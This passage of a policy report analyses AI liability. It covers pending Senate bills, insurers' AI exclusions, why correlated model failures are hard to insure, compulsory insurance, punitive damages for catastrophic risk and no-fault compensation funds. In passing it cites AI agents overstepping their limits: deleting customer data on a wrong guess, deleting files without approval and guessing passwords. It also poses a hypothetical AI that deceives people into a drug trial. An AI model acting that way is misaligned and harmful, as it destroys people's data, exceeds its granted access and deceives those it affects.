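The issue is more serious for a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the federal government stop releases, and override state AI laws. If the government could have blocked a model and did not, its developer would point that out to juries. The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not check whether it had a savings clause.

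Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, has a fairly broad clause preserving existing law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) quotes its promise not to displace any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". People could therefore still sue for negligence and product liability. The clause is less certain to protect California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming their AI, because that law applies only to AI. Blackburn's draft would also create federal claims much like those in the AI LEAD Act, under which a victim need not prove that a safer design was available if the actual one was manifestly unreasonable.

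On this evidence, the third prediction is only half right. The fight has started before Congress has passed any rules, but it is mostly about state statutes, with the RISE Act as the main exception. Even critics of strict liability want ordinary lawsuits to continue. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposed a three-year national pause on conflicting rules but also aimed to "clarify and reinforce the common law". The dispute over lawsuits may come later, once developers have a federal approval to cite.

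### Is the duty coming sooner than it did for cars?

Congress had not enacted any of these measures by early December 2026, and most had not reached a formal stage:

| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | In negotiation in September 2026, without a public text |
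| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's two bills | Model texts for state legislatures |

Reports conflict over whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Either way, any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

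Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, thinks the AI LEAD Act is unlikely to pass as written. Americans have always left product liability mostly to the states, and opponents filibustered an attempt at a national law in the 1980s. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' national group, among the bill's endorsers. Trial lawyers also helped defeat no-fault insurance, and in both cases they favored the option that lets more people sue.

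The idea of this duty has arrived faster for AI than it did for cars, partly because the theory already existed from car cases. Americans had been dying in car crashes for decades before anyone argued seriously in court that carmakers should plan for crashes. Choi published the argument for software three years before ChatGPT appeared, and senators proposed a federal duty less than three years after it.

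No appeals court has yet recognized the duty. The bills mostly support the prediction that victims will need proof of a safer design, since the AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both normally require it. But the bills could also bring the duty sooner than predicted, because a single act of Congress could impose it nationwide at once, while crashworthiness spread from state to state over more than twenty years.

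If Congress does nothing, the timing of any such duty depends on which cases reach an appeals court. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in a statement that courts see only the cases in front of them and "may be slow to respond". Developers can also delay a ruling by settling, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*.

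## Could AI harms be insured, or paid for without proof of fault?

A victim who wins in court still has to collect the money. Many businesses that use AI agents are small, and a judgment against one may be as hard to collect as a judgment against an uninsured driver in the 1920s. The fourth prediction is that lawmakers will require insurance before they drop the need to prove fault, as they did with cars. An insurance requirement only works if insurers are willing to sell the coverage.

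### Exclusions and new policies

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies did not mention AI, so they could cover harm by an AI system even though the insurer had never charged for that risk. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent coverage made up over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Its lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business.

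Insurers are now removing this coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that involve generative AI (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusions insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies and that most customers haven't checked their policies.

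Suppose a restaurant asks a chatbot to write its allergy notice, the notice leaves out peanuts, and a customer falls ill. The insurer would pay under the old policy, but under a broad AI exclusion it could refuse because a chatbot wrote the notice, even though a tired employee might have made the same mistake. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

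Specialist insurers are selling some of the excluded coverage separately. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, announced in November, for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. The largest specialist policies pay up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider far too little for the biggest companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 policies and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI failure. It finds that insurers specialize, for instance in models that lose accuracy or in fraud using faked video, so a business could buy an AI policy and still lack coverage for the failure it suffers. The comparison relies mostly on public descriptions, which may overstate what the contracts cover.

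Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. That exclusion would be awkward to apply to PocketOS. Its insurer could blame the deletion on Claude's wrong guess and refuse to pay, while PocketOS could blame Railway's access token. Settling the dispute would require detailed logs, and perhaps running the same request again on the model alone.

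### Why crashes are easier to insure

Insurers exclude these losses because many customers could have the same accident at once. Leung and colleagues list six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should be accidental, predictable in frequency and size, independent of one another and limited in amount. The price should suit both sides, and customers should have little reason to cause the loss. Car crashes meet these conditions fairly well. AI agents make most of them hard to meet, especially independence.

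Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 crash in any year. It also covers 100,000 businesses that use the same AI model. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a fault in the model costs every one of them $20,000.

| | Drivers | Businesses using one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost in most years | $19 million to $21 million | Nothing |
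| Cost in the worst year of a hundred | About $22 million | $2 billion |

The insurer could charge each driver $230 and almost never lose money. If it charged each business the same, it would need 87 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. It would have to keep about $2 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for tying up that money, each business's premium would rise by $1,000.

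The example is plausible because three developers supply the models for over 80 percent of business use. Real faults would rarely hit every customer, though, and many companies that build agents also keep a second developer's model as a backup. A similar failure happened with ordinary software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the American losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

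Losses are also hard to predict, because agents change faster than insurers can collect claims data. Trout's company estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. The company admits that the data is noisy, and the worst single losses seem to be growing. But insurers can sometimes manage without much data. Nuclear insurers set fairly accurate prices in the 1970s by sending engineers to inspect the plants. AI insurers could similarly test an agent before insuring it and keep testing it afterward. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores the related method of estimating losses from records of what agents do.

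### Should insurance be compulsory?

Some AI systems already need insurance or other proof that claims can be paid. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to show that they can pay $5 million in claims. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to carry insurance. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its 2022 proposal. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its catastrophic harm bill lists no duty to insure, and compulsory insurance is not a main feature of the bills in Congress.

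There are two reasons to require insurance. The first, which comes from car law, is that a careless person may not have the money to pay for the harm they cause. That reason applies to a small deployer whose agent deletes a stranger's records, but hardly to OpenAI, except in a disaster. The second is that an insurer who must pay for a disaster has reason to prevent it. For example, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that fire insurers founded the body that still writes many American fire safety codes.

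*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a broad requirement, covering many companies for mostly small accidents, would do little for the second purpose, because developers' incentives are most distorted for catastrophes, which such policies would probably exclude. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) instead proposes that the required coverage rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money. If insurers refused to cover any advanced model, as some are now refusing to cover AI in ordinary policies, the requirement would amount to a ban.

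The fourth prediction therefore remains mostly untested for AI agents. Unlike car owners, who could buy liability insurance before Massachusetts made it compulsory, many businesses are losing the AI coverage they had.

### Disasters too large to pay for

No insurance policy would cover a trillion-dollar disaster, and no developer could pay for one. Weil proposes charging developers for part of the risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

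The award would be 200 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional, and judges normally require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small harms linked to larger risks may be hard to identify, and that the awards would confuse developers about what to fix.

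The weakest part of this method is the estimate of the risk. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, a jury that put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in 100,000 would add $10 million to the damages, and one that put it at 1 in 1,000 would add $1 billion. Nobody could prove either figure. Weil correctly replies that regulators would have to make the same guess earlier, with less evidence, but a regulator's mistake would not give a few plaintiffs a fortune. He also concedes that the method fails if disasters come without smaller accidents first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he acknowledged that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

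### Making the manufacturer pay for every crash

Other proposals would drop the question of fault for ordinary accidents. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose that makers of highly automated cars pay into a fund covering every injury arising from the cars' operation. The fund would replace lawsuits against the makers over those injuries, starting once a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated.

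Kyle Logue, another law professor, goes further in an essay for the Cato Institute. He would make carmakers pay for crashes involving any new car, including cars driven by people. A victim would have to prove only that the harm arose from the car's use, and would probably recover medical bills, lost income and property damage but nothing for pain. Carmakers would add the expected cost to the price. If an ordinary car caused $6,000 of losses over its life and a driverless one $2,000, the driverless car would gain a $4,000 price advantage.

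Logue expects carmakers to pass much of the risk to car insurers, which can charge careless drivers more. His plan leaves difficult questions open, including how long a carmaker would stay liable for an old car and how poorer families would afford a new one.

Either plan would suit Waymo, which already builds the driving system and runs the cars. Developers of general AI models usually charge by use, so unlike carmakers, they could add a small fee to each task. But the fee would not reflect the risk, which depends on how each customer uses the model, and a developer that had to pay for every loss would also have to cover losses due to PocketOS's missing backups.

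It would also be harder to decide which losses to cover. People generally agree on whether a car was involved in an accident, but if a company fires someone after a manager reads an AI summary, it is much less clear that the loss "arose from" the AI.

### What a fund would have to decide

American law already compensates some injuries without proof of fault. For nuclear accidents, Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Based on this precedent, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends limited strict liability with compulsory insurance for the most advanced AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable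 AI system, so developers should bear the largest risks themselves. He is more concerned with preventing a disaster than with compensating its victims, which a nuclear-style scheme does better.

Vaccine injury compensation is the closer model for ordinary injuries. After lawsuits drove several vaccine makers out of the market, Congress created a compensation fund in 1986, financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. People whose injuries are not on the table must prove the cause, which can take years.

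An AI fund could use a similar table for harms that leave a clear record, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or an agent deleting a stranger's files without anyone's approval. It could do little for the family of a teenager who died after months of conversations with a chatbot, because the two sides dispute the cause.

The vaccine tax is the same for a safer vaccine as for a riskier one, so it gives makers no reason to improve safety. A flat fee on AI use would have the same flaw, though a fund could charge developers with bad records more, as Quebec eventually did with drivers. It would be harder for a fund to replace the disclosure that lawsuits force. In the vaccine program, the injured person files a claim against the government, so the manufacturer does not have to defend itself or hand over its files. The Pinto lawsuit exposed Ford's crash tests, but an AI fund modeled on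 the vaccine program might leave such evidence with the developer. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers, too, have helped customers hide damaging information, and they want governments to require reports of serious incidents.

### Which lesson of car no-fault applies?

No-fault car insurance paid victims quickly, but it cost more than its supporters had promised and lost political support. The cost is the most relevant warning for AI. Rising medical bills overwhelmed several state systems even though insurers were covering a fixed kind of accident. AI is spreading into new kinds of work each year, so a fund that paid for any harm AI caused would face new kinds of claims as well as more of them.

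A no-fault scheme for AI harms seems less likely to lose political support if a few developers pay for it and it replaces lawsuits for the harms it covers. The nuclear and vaccine schemes have lasted for decades on those terms, partly because the industries wanted protection from liability. Michigan's drivers, by contrast, saw the cost of no-fault insurance in their own premiums.

Quick payment matters to victims with small losses, but it does not require giving up on fault. Under a rule like Britain's for self-driving cars, the landlord's insurer would first pay the accountant for her deleted files, then argue with the developer over whether it was at fault for its agent guessing passwords.
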